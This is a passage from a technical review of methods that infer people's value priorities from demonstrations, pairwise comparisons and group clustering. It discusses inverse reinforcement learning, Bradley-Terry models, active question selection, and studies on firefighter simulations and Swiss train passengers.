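| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |

The largest error in any weight was 0.002. The agreement is notable because random pairs contain many options that an agent rarely takes, and IRL by itself can't rank those. Here the grounding had already scored them on each value, so the program only needed to find the relative weights of the two values.

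The average difference between the predicted and actual visit counts was below 0.005. This is limited evidence of a close match, because the average covers every combination of state and action, including many that a firefighter almost never meets. With the preprint's 1,200 states and seven actions, a 50-step run visits each combination only about 0.006 times on average. Simulated runs are a clearer check. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated 1,000 runs from each original policy and each learned one. The average alignment with each value differed between original and learned policies by at most about 0.02, on totals between 2.9 and 4.9.

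Using simulated agents helped make such accuracy possible. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the visit counts in step 2 directly from each agent's policy, without using any demonstrations. This is like knowing that a driver takes the highway on exactly 60% of days in the long run.

Sampled runs would have been much less informative, because the six firefighters behaved fairly similarly. The one who cared only about proximity averaged 4.25 on professionalism, compared with 4.91 for the one who cared only about professionalism. Shifting the weight by 0.2 changed this average by about 0.13, while the averages from 1,000 runs varied by 0.03 to 0.06 between repetitions. With 1,000 recorded runs, a program's estimates of the weights would probably have been off by several hundredths.

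Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also generated the agents' policies by soft value iteration, the same procedure that the program uses to predict behaviour, so the program's model of how agents choose, including its sensitivity, was correct by construction. This may be why the learned weights sum to almost exactly 1. If the firefighters had been twice as decisive, Algorithm 2 would have returned weights twice as large.

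The experiment shows that the algorithm finds the right weights when its assumptions hold and its data are perfect. In Roadworld, the algorithm matched the agents' routes but not always their weights, because fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together.

*Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Ikenaga and Arai, 2024) also uses IRL to estimate weights from a sequence of decisions, a method proposed as an alternative to interviewing decision-makers or asking them for one-to-one comparisons. Ikenaga and Arai tested it on a standard benchmark problem, so it is likewise unclear how well it would work on a person's choices.

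### Learning the rewards and the weights together

Algorithm 2 requires the value rewards as an input, but research on multi-objective IRL includes cases in which some or all of the separate rewards are unknown. *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Kishikawa and Arai, 2021) treats this as a problem of splitting a table of numbers into two smaller ones. In general, such a table could have a row for each agent and a column for each option, with the agent's overall score for that option in each cell. Factorising it means looking for a table of weights and a table of value scores whose product is the original table.

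An example with two drivers shows what this method can and can't recover. Ada puts 0.75 of her importance weight on efficiency, and Ben puts 0.75 of his on sustainability. The table uses costs so that all the numbers are positive.

| | City route | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Time cost | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Fuel cost | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Ada's overall cost (0.75 time, 0.25 fuel) | 1.85 | 1.875 |
| Ben's overall cost (0.25 time, 0.75 fuel) | 1.95 | 1.425 |

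A program given only the last two rows could split them into the time and fuel costs and the true weights. But it could equally treat Ada's row as one value and Ben's row as another, and report that each driver cares about a single value. Both solutions reproduce the two rows exactly, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The values are unlabelled in either solution, so someone would still have to decide from the recovered scores whether they represent sustainability or something else.

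*Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates the rewards and weights together and keeps the weights within their constraints, which it says earlier methods failed to do when the rewards were unknown. It reports better estimates than traditional methods on basic benchmark problems. The constraints rule out some solutions but, as Ada and Ben show, can still leave more than one.

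*Learning from Diverse Experts* considers several experts with different preferences. Its method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a separate list of rewards for each expert and penalises differences between the lists. The penalty favours explaining disagreements between experts by differences in their weights, and it resembles the assumption that everyone in a group shares a grounding. If two experts mean different things by fairness, the penalty would make that harder to detect.

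### Norms from demonstrations, weights from questions

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then uses answers to its questions to estimate how much each reward should count. The weights therefore apply to experts, or to the norms they demonstrate, rather than to named values.

The first stage uses adversarial IRL. One neural network learns to imitate the expert, while another learns to tell the expert's steps from the imitator's. The second network contains a reward function, which comes to give higher rewards to steps the expert would take. Peschl and colleagues divide each reward function's output by the total reward its imitator earns, because a reward on a very large scale would let a single answer rule out most possible weights.

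In the second stage, the program starts with all allowed weights equally likely and repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the combined reward, using the average of the weights that are still plausible.
2. Show someone two trajectories from that policy and ask which is better.
3. Use the Bradley-Terry formula to make weights that predicted the answer more likely and the others less likely.

The program searches for pairs of trajectories where either answer would rule out many weights. Asking about two trajectories would be wasteful if nearly all plausible weights favoured the same one.

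Peschl and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where six people are lost in a burning building. The program received a hand-written reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher. It learned about helping people from 50 demonstrations by a simulated agent that tried to save as many as possible. It then received simulated answers to 25 questions, which always favoured saving more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. The final policy saved 5.76 of the six people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A method by Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people after 1,000 questions but scored only 12.3 on the fire. But that method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the difference between 25 and 1,000 questions.

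In a second world, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and vases broke if it stepped on them. One simulated expert helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues set target ratios for the three tasks, using every combination of 1, 2 and 3, and asked 25 questions for each. Most of the resulting policies came close to the target.

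The program could learn to avoid breaking vases without being asked about them. With appropriate targets, some policies delivered a reasonable number of packages and broke no vases. Breakage increased with the weight on delivery, because the hand-written delivery reward ignored vases. Peschl and colleagues then removed that reward and gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases, yet breakage still fell during training. Both experts' rewards discouraged breakage, so no combination of them with non-negative weights could encourage it. They point out that this protection fails if even one of the rewards is unsafe.

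When 10% of the answers to 50 questions were random, the method's policies ended up much further from their targets. Increasing the share of random answers beyond that did less additional damage. Even with 30% random answers, a program that chose its questions carefully did slightly better than one that asked random questions and received perfect answers. All the demonstrations and answers were simulated, and Peschl and colleagues expect people to be less consistent.

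### Switching between a goal and a constraint

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) learn a constraint from demonstrations but let the user set its importance. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player earns 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for winning and 200 for eating a ghost, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. The program was given these rewards but had to learn an unwritten rule against eating ghosts from 100 demonstrations by a simulated player that avoided eating them and made a random move 3% of the time.

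IRL clearly recovered the rule against eating ghosts. The learned reward was −971 for eating a ghost, +55 for winning and −234 for losing. A policy trained on this reward ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points, close to the maximum of 1,370 possible without eating any. A policy trained only on the game's own rewards scored 1,676.

A third component chose between the two policies at every step, based on the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat. A number λ between 0 and 1 determined how much the constraint counted. For moderate values of λ, the component learned to follow the constraint when there were edible ghosts and to play for points when there were none. Noothigattu and colleagues combined policies rather than rewards so that an observer could see which policy was in control at any moment.

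The program didn't learn λ, and Noothigattu and colleagues leave learning it from demonstrations to future work. Their results suggest this would be difficult. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22. Someone who watched an agent leave the ghosts alone could infer that λ was above about 0.22, but not whether it was 0.3 or 0.9.

Noothigattu and colleagues also ran IRL on 100 games by the policy that played only for points, where the true reward was known. Winning is worth two and a half times as much as eating a ghost in the true reward, but it was worth only about half as much as eating a ghost in the recovered reward. They considered the two rewards almost equivalent because both lead to nearly the same play. The recovered reward is good enough for copying a player, but the difference would be a serious error in a description of what the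 player cares about.

### Human behaviour

More recent work has moved towards learning from comparisons. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) develops a version of multi-objective IRL that learns from comparisons. *LEMUR* (2026) uses no demonstrations, and learns both unknown objectives and the policies that balance them from several teachers with conflicting preferences. LEMUR outperformed earlier methods in simulated control and robotics tasks. Its main tests used scripted teachers, with a small human experiment to show that the approach is feasible.

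*Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) applies IRL to recorded human behaviour in real-life problems to understand how experts manage conflicting objectives. In such settings, a program usually has a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions to see what happens, so Likmeta and colleagues chose algorithms that work from the recordings alone. Algorithm 2 can't be used directly in these settings because its steps 4 and 5 require a model of how actions change the state.

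Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested their approach on real sequences of decisions. The Firefighters results were clear because the recovered weights could be checked against the true ones. That check won't be possible with real data, because nobody knows a real firefighter's true weights.

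## How are value priorities learned from pairwise choices?

A program can learn from a driver's choice between two routes in a survey without modelling every road she could have taken. It needs only her choice and the alignment of each route with each value, which the grounding supplies. Pairwise choices also help when people can't demonstrate what they want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the examples of moving a robot arm with many joints and driving aggressively. They add that people struggle to put a number on how good a trajectory is, so their method has people choose the better of two.

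### From answers to weights

For each question, the program subtracts one option's alignment scores from the other's. In the two-route example, the highway scores 0.3 lower than the city route on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability. With weights w₁ on efficiency and w₂ on sustainability, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(highway) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.3w₁ − 0.8w₂)).

This is a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences in alignment. The program searches for the weights that make the driver's answers most probable.

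As with recorded behaviour, one pair of routes can't determine two weights, so the program also asks about the driver's second trip, on which the highway scores 0.5 lower than the other route on efficiency and 0.5 higher on sustainability. If the driver picks the highway 55% of the time on the first trip and 38% on the second, only weights of about 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability predict both figures. In practice, people tend to give the same answer when asked the same question again, so a survey would vary the routes and ask about each pair once.

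### Consistency and the size of the weights

The ratio of a person's weights determines how she ranks the routes, and their sum measures how consistently she chooses the route that scores higher under those weights.

| Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Sum | Highway, first trip | Highway, second trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 55% | 38% |
| 20, 10 | 30 | 88% | 1% |

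The three drivers have identical priorities. Dividing each driver's fitted weights by their sum recovers those priorities. The sum is also worth reporting because it shows how far to trust a prediction about any single choice.

Some methods fix the sum at 1 from the start. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Their program also learns the grounding, so it can still fit consistent answers by scaling up the alignment scores. But those scores are the same for everyone, so the model can't distinguish a careful chooser from a careless one with the same priorities.

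Perfectly consistent answers cause a different problem. If the driver always takes the highway on the first trip and never on the second, any weights that give efficiency between 50% and 73% of the total rank both pairs correctly. Doubling such weights always improves the fit, so the regression can never find a best set. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) prevent this by limiting the square root of the sum of the squared weights to at most 1. They reason that multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves a person's preferences unchanged. But the limit also caps how decisive the model can make anyone, which is the same problem that a fixed sensitivity causes in IRL. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) describe how a program could learn a separate sensitivity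 along with the weights, which would remove this cap.

### When the order of the weights is meaningful

The order of the weights depends on the units of the scores, so it does not by itself show that the driver puts efficiency first. If time were measured in units a third as long, the fitted weight on efficiency would fall from 2 to 0.67, below the weight on sustainability, but every prediction would stay the same.

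One remedy is to multiply each weight by the range of that value's scores across the options, which gives a product that doesn't depend on units. On the first trip the product is 0.6 for efficiency and 0.8 for sustainability, and on the second it is 1.0 and 0.5. The order of the values then depends on the options, which seems right, because people can hardly say whether time matters more than fuel without knowing how much of each is at stake. Anyone who publishes an order of values should therefore also report the range of options behind it.

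Inferring the order of the weights also requires enough answers. With 20 answers on each trip, the estimated difference between the driver's two weights would be about 1.0 with a standard error of 0.92, so the probability that efficiency has the larger weight would be roughly 86%. With 100 answers on each trip, that probability would be 99%. An 86% probability is enough to report that efficiency probably weighs more, but not to rank it first without qualification. The training procedure can add more uncertainty. For one group of Swiss train passengers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found an average weight of 0.70 on travel time, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across ten training runs on the same data.

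It may not be necessary to distinguish near-equal weights. Two people who weight a pair of values 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 disagree only when the gain on one value and the loss on the other are within about 4% of each other. If such choices are rare, treating the weights as equal makes almost no difference.

### When people can't choose

When someone finds two options equally good, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues record the answer as 0.5, halfway between preferring one and preferring the other. This pulls the two options' scores together, but two people who both answer "equal" then look the same as two people who choose opposite options.

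Bıyık and colleagues treat "about equal" as a third answer with its own probability. Their model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + score of b − score of a)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(a) × P(b).

If δ is 0, nobody ever answers "about equal" and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. If δ is 1, the value they used, the driver with weights of 2 and 1 would call the two routes about equal 46% of the time, choose the highway 31% of the time and the city route 23%. In their simulations, offering the third answer reduced wrong answers and sped up learning.

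### Choosing the next question

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and often far less. For example, a driver who hates delays and one who merely dislikes them will both reject a route that is slower and burns more fuel. Sadigh and colleagues therefore have the program design its own questions, choosing the pair of trajectories for which the answer should rule out the most candidate weights.

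Suppose a driver always takes the route that scores higher for her, and her weight on efficiency could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Her choice on the first trip shows whether the weight is above or below 0.73, so it might rule out only 27% of the possible weights. Her choice on the second trip shows whether the weight is above or below 0.5, which rules out half of them either way, so the second trip is the better one to ask about. If the program could always find two routes that split the remaining range in half, seven answers would narrow the weight to a range of less than 0.01.

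Real answers contain mistakes, so the program makes candidates less plausible instead of deleting them. As Bıyık and Sadigh describe it, the procedure is as follows:

1. Treat all allowed weights as equally likely.
2. Draw a sample of weights from the current belief (1,000 in their experiments).
3. For each possible pair of trajectories, compute the average probability of each answer across the sample. An answer with average probability p would remove a share 1 − p of the belief.
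4. Ask about the pair for which the less informative answer removes the largest share.
5. Multiply the plausibility of each set of weights by the probability it gave to the person's answer, and return to step 2.

Bıyık and colleagues call this rule volume removal and found a flaw in it. If the program offers a choice between two copies of the same trajectory, each answer has a probability of one half under every candidate. The question gets the highest possible score in step 4 because either answer removes half of the belief. But neither answer changes the candidates' relative plausibility, so the program learns nothing.

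Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the current belief leaves the answer uncertain. The second is high when even a person with known weights would answer almost at random, so subtracting it penalises questions that people would find hard. The table compares the two rules for a program that has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely drivers. One has weights of 20 on efficiency and 10 on sustainability, and the other has the reverse.

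| Question | Share removed by the less informative answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| City route or the same city route | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| First trip | 0.06 | 0.06 bits |
| Second trip | 0.50 | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal doesn't distinguish the useless question from the best one, and in practice it tends to produce nearly identical pairs. Participants in Bıyık and colleagues' studies rated information-gain questions as easier than volume-removal questions on all three tasks. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, each participant saw 15 questions from each rule in random order. However, Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which easy questions could mislead people into thinking that the robot had not understood what it had learned.

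The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question imposes a burden, such as taking up the person's time, the program should stop as soon as no available question would provide enough information to justify that burden. Someone still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the person's time.

The best rule depends on the purpose. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes a rule based on regret for finding the best behaviour rather than the reward function. Such a rule could ignore a difference in weights that never changes the best route, but a description of someone's value system should include that difference.

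### How many questions does it take?

Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people to answer 150 questions each about simulated driving and throwing. Each task had four features with unknown weights, which could be negative. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable results in throwing. Value weights are usually defined as non-negative. With four values, this would rule out 15 of every 16 candidate sets of weights before the first question, so learning a value system might take somewhat fewer answers.

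Designing one question at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds per question across five tasks. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to between 4 and 6 seconds by preparing ten questions at once. Their best method starts with 200 promising questions, finds the two most similar, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain. However, with batches, the answers to earlier questions can't be used to choose later ones in the same batch.

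Two of the ten drivers had unusual weights on avoiding collisions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other saw some collisions as near misses and found them acceptable for the sake of speed. Like Berta in the fairness example, the second driver may have disagreed with the others about what the value means (here, what counts as a collision) rather than how much it matters.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews methods that consult a person while searching for a good compromise between several objectives. Only two of them used active learning to choose their questions. The others chose questions at random, showed a varied selection, or kept asking about the best solution so far, which risks missing a better one elsewhere.

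### Questions from language models

All these methods choose from pairs of options that a program can score in advance. A language model can ask open questions instead. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies the information-gain idea to such questions, using a language model to estimate how informative each would be. In one test, it had to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users. A language model played each user, answering questions based on a short description of that user's taste. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from a model that chose its own questions or from an entropy-based rule.

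This kind of questioning could reveal a value that nobody had put on the list, which pairwise choices cannot do. But it produces a description in words, which someone would still have to turn into weights over a grounding. The simulated users also had settled tastes, unlike many real people.

A language model may also favour some kinds of information over others. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how such leanings shape a series of questions, and notes that other people may value different information from the questioner. A model that favours questions about fairness over questions about comfort could estimate the weight on fairness precisely but have to guess the weight on comfort.

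### Options, trajectories and questionnaires

The simplest questions describe each option by a few attributes, such as the price and duration of a train journey. People can answer many such questions quickly, but only the listed attributes can influence the answer.

Showing people whole trajectories gives them a fuller picture of what would happen and lets them react to things the study's designers left out, but it is also harder work. One participant in the robot study by Bıyık and colleagues found it tricky to work out what the comparisons were about. For sequences of decisions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have each person compare two trajectories overall and then on each value separately. They also prefer to ask questions while the program is learning, partly because this encourages people to reflect on their values. That is a reasonable aim, but the questions may change the priorities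 they are supposed to measure.

A more direct approach is to ask people how much each value matters to them. The best-known questionnaires of this kind in psychology are Shalom Schwartz's. In one, people rate a list of values as guiding principles in their lives, and in another, they say how much they resemble the people in a series of short descriptions. Such questionnaires cover many values quickly and need no grounding.

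For the same reason, their results don't translate directly into value weights. Someone who rates sustainability 7 and efficiency 5 has not said how many minutes she would give up to save a litre of fuel. A ranking reveals even less. If a driver ranks efficiency first, and this means it has the larger weight in the units of the example, that weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. She would take the highway on the first trip if it was 0.6 and the city route if it was 0.8. Asking for the weights directly would avoid the translation, but according to the 2026 review of interactive methods, people find direct preference information difficult to supply. A questionnaire may be more useful for giving the program a starting belief, which it then corrects using the person's choices, because people's ratings and choices can disagree.

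### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. In both cases a person chooses from a set of options and usually picks one that scores well. For a comparison, the set contains the two options on show. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. If the choices are independent given the weights, the probability of all of them is the product

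P(c₁, …, cₙ | w) = Π exp(βᵢ × score of cᵢ) / Σ exp(βᵢ × score of c),

where cᵢ is the person's i-th choice, the sum runs over all the options c in the set for that choice, and the scores use the weights w. The coefficient βᵢ states how reliable that kind of evidence is.

A third route shows what demonstrations and stated preferences each add. Suppose the driver could also take a ring road, which scores −3.0 on efficiency and −1.0 on sustainability, and that she always takes the best route for her. If she takes the highway, it must beat both alternatives. It beats the city route only if her efficiency weight is below 0.73, and the ring road only if the weight is above 0.18. A comparison between the highway and the city route would have given only the upper limit. But the demonstration doesn't reveal which of the other two routes she prefers. If the program asks and she picks the city route,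 her weight must be above 0.45, which halves the remaining range.

The lower limit of 0.18 depends on the assumption that she knew about the ring road. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes the set of options behind a demonstration, and that a wrong guess about those options can lead to wrong conclusions. A comparison avoids this risk because the person is shown both options.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the combination in three simulated tasks. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, their program learned as much about the weights as it did from 20 to 35 comparisons alone. More demonstrations didn't always help. In the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one. The team then had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants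 thought the robot did the task better after the second kind of training and preferred to use that system, but didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that a program should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the program can choose better questions once it has seen the demonstration. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because picking the best question at each step doesn't necessarily produce the best series. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration gave a small but consistent advantage. When Jeon and colleagues let a program choose which kind of evidence to request, they similarly found that demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later.

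The shared formula assumes that the same weights produce both demonstrations and comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a driver's demonstrations and comparisons reflect different priorities, and fitting one set of weights to both would produce a compromise between them. The reliability coefficients would then determine which priorities counted for more, although the difference has nothing to do with reliability.

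## How are the value systems of a whole group learned?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a society by one shared grounding, a small number of value systems built on it, and an assignment of each person to one of those value systems. The people who share a value system form a cluster. This approach falls between learning one value system per person and learning one for everyone. Suppose a planner wants to run trains for 388 passengers and has nine recorded choices from each. If the planner learned a separate value system for each passenger, most of the weights would be very uncertain, and 388 value systems are too many to plan a timetable around. A single value system learned from everyone's choices would be easier to use, but it would mostly describe the majority.

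### Coherence, representativeness and conciseness

Coherence measures how well the shared grounding matches people's judgements about single values, such as which of two routes is more comfortable. It is the share of each person's judgements that the grounding reproduces, averaged over people and values.

Representativeness does the same for overall choices. It is the share of a person's choices that her cluster's value system reproduces, averaged over everyone.

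Conciseness measures how different the clusters are. For each pair of clusters, the program calculates the share of comparisons in which their value systems rank two options differently. Conciseness is the smallest of these shares. If it is 0, at least two clusters make identical predictions and one of them is redundant. Conciseness is undefined when there is only one cluster.

Suppose four drivers weight efficiency at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and put the remaining weight on sustainability. They choose between the highway and another route on each of the two earlier trips, and then between the highway and the ring road.

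| Weight on efficiency | First trip | Second trip | Highway or ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Highway | Highway | Ring road |
| 0.3 | Highway | Highway | Highway |
| 0.6 | Highway | Other route | Highway |
| 0.9 | City route | Other route | Highway |

The best single value system reproduces 8 of these 12 choices, a representativeness of 0.67. Two value systems can reproduce 10, or 0.83. Efficiency weights of 0.3 and 0.6 do this, but they lead to different choices only on the second trip, so their conciseness is 0.33. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 also reproduce 10 choices, and they lead to different choices on all three questions, so their conciseness is 1.

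To balance the two goals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues maximise conciseness / (1 − representativeness), a ratio adapted from the Dunn index, a standard score for clusterings. This ratio is 2 for the moderate pair of weights and 6 for the extreme pair. A program that maximised it with two clusters would therefore describe the four drivers as two opposed groups, although two of them are moderates.

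### The learning loop

The program has a neural network for each value and a set of weights for each cluster. It searches for the best clustering only among groundings that are as coherent as possible.

The supplement to the train study shows that learning the grounding first and then keeping it fixed can fail when people give only yes-or-no judgements. Suppose option X is best on the first value and worst on the second, Y is the reverse, and Z is in between on both. Someone ranks X first, Y second and Z last. If X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce her ranking. But Z could equally score (0.3, 0.7), which fits the same judgements about each value. Its overall score is then a weighted average of the scores of X and Y, so no weights can put it last. Graded labels would have settled which scores were right, but without them the program also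 has to use people's overall choices.

It therefore learns everything together:

1. Fill a memory with several randomly generated descriptions of the society.
2. Pick one, favouring those with a high ratio of conciseness to error. Occasionally mutate it by adding or removing a cluster and adding random noise to the networks and weights.
3. Assign each person to the cluster whose value system best reproduces her choices.
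4. Adjust the weights and the grounding slightly to lower the loss.
5. For each value, raise the penalty for errors if its coherence has fallen below the best level so far. Otherwise, let the penalty shrink a little.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times, put the result back in the memory, remove the worst description if the memory is full, and return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of expectation-maximisation, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted from MaxMin-RLHF, a method that clusters people by their overall preferences. The loss in step 4 is

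L = error on overall choices − separation between clusters + Σ λᵢ × (error on judgements about value i).

The λᵢ are Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable penalties of step 5. If the program starts to distort the meaning of comfort to predict more choices, the penalty on comfort rises until the distortion costs more than it gains. (Both papers print a minus sign before the λ terms in their objective, which would reward a bad grounding. The algorithm listing in the 2026 supplement has the plus sign.)

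The mutations in step 2 help the program escape poor clusterings. Steps 3 and 4 improve the existing clusters, so if a random start splits the cost-conscious passengers between two clusters, small adjustments may never reunite them. After a mutation, the program skips step 3 once so that a new cluster gets some training before people can leave it.

### Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train connections. The survey described each connection by travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

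Nobody had asked the passengers about these values, so the researchers built the labels from route features. The faster connection counted as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A connection counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where neither connection had both, the researchers set no comfort label and left that comparison to the network.

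| Model | Representativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One value system, grounding learned first | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| One value system | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Three value systems | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| One value system, penalties never adjusted | 0.895 | 0.642 (time) to 0.949 (comfort) |
| One scoring function, no values | 0.964 | About 0.5 or less |

The perfect coherence shows that the networks learned the researchers' rules. It isn't evidence that passengers agree on what comfort is, because the same rules produced everyone's labels. The model in the fourth row used constant penalties instead of multipliers. It predicted more choices, but its "time efficiency" score contradicted the labels derived from actual travel times in over a third of cases, a mismatch the multipliers prevent.

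The method didn't determine how many groups there were. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried setting the maximum number of clusters anywhere from 2 to 12, and the program always ended up with the maximum. Two clusters gave the best Dunn ratio, but their representativeness was only 0.815, barely above that of the single value system, so the researchers chose three.

| | Comfort cluster | Time cluster | Cost cluster | Everyone |
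|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of ten runs) | 262 | 88 | 38 | 388 |
| Weight on time | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.05 | |
| Weight on cost | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 | |
| Weight on comfort | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.06 | |
| Representativeness | 0.865 | 0.797 | 0.816 | 0.845 |
| On business | 6% | 23% | 3% | 9% |
| Shopping | 9% | 3% | 16% | 8% |
| Average household income | $75,090 | $84,128 | $69,294 | $76,508 |

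The program was not trained on the last three rows, so they provide some independent evidence that the clusters are meaningful. About 20 of the 88 people in the time cluster were travelling on business, compared with an expected 8. The pattern for shoppers is much weaker, with about 6 people out of 38 compared with an expected 3. The researchers report that the patterns recurred across their ten training runs, but every run used the same 388 people, so this is weak evidence that another sample would show them.

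Each passenger had the same trip purpose for all nine choices, so the data can't separate the effect of a passenger's values from the effect of the trip's purpose. Somebody who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest ticket on a weekend trip. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) allows for this by letting value systems depend on context.

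### Do most passengers value comfort?

In the table, two-thirds of Swiss train passengers have value systems that give little weight to anything except comfort, and the model with a single value system gave comfort a weight of 0.99. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that comfort's weight is so high because it was the one value whose meaning they had left partly open, so the weight may not reflect how much passengers care about comfort.

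When one connection has fewer changes but runs less often than another, the comfort rule doesn't apply, so the network can rate either as more comfortable without losing coherence. The network's inputs also include price and travel time. If the connection with fewer changes is also cheaper and most people choose it, the easiest way to predict their choices is to rate it as more comfortable. The comfort score then partly reflects what people chose, so a large weight on it is unsurprising.

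The model that learned the grounding first could not do this, because its comfort score was fixed before it was trained on any choices. Its representativeness was only 0.750. The difference of about 6 percentage points fits this explanation, although some of it could come from legitimate adjustments to the size of the scores, as in the example of X, Y and Z. A simple check would be to leave out the 28% of open cases, or ask passengers which connection they find more comfortable, and see whether the comfort cluster remains.

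The rise from 0.807 to 0.845 is also weaker evidence for separate groups than it appears. It amounts to one more correct prediction for every three people, and the study reports no test on held-out choices. Assigning people to clusters improves the fit even if the population contains no groups. For example, suppose three value systems each matched every person's choices 80% of the time, with independent errors. Picking the best of the three for each person, based on nine choices, would raise representativeness to about 0.91.

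The last row of the first results table is harder to interpret. A single scoring function with no values and no clusters reproduced 96.4% of the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, and that their method gives up some accuracy for an explanation. They may be right, in which case some of the apparent differences between groups could come from forcing a complicated but shared preference into three weighted sums. But the networks had roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters for 3,492 choices, and each passenger had judged different pairs of connections, so the scoring function may have memorised many of the answers.

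### Firefighters and cars

In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions. The new version, SVSL-P, learns a value system and a policy for each cluster. It first trains on a fixed set of comparisons until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85. It then acts in the simulated environment, and at regular intervals people compare trajectories it has produced, both overall and on each value. SVSL-P uses these comparisons to update the grounding, the weights and the clusters, then trains the policies on the new rewards. A single network represents all the policies by taking the value weights as an input.

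The tests used two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters in the Firefighters domain, three for each of five value systems. The other had 28 drivers with 14 value systems, in a domain where a car crosses a grid of roads. The values in the driving domain are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). This time, the researchers set aside half of each agent's original comparisons for testing.

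The researchers compared SVSL-P with SVSL and PbMORL. SVSL, the train study's algorithm, learns only from the fixed comparisons. Like SVSL-P, PbMORL, which Mu and colleagues published in 2024, collects comparisons during training. It doesn't form clusters, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the set that matched it best.

| | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P | True rewards |
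|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters** | | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 | |
| Clusters | 2 | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Hypervolume | 0 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| **Car** | | | | |
| Representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 | |
| Clusters | 1–5 | 5–9 | 4–6 | 14 |
| Hypervolume (100,000s) | 0.48 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.23 |

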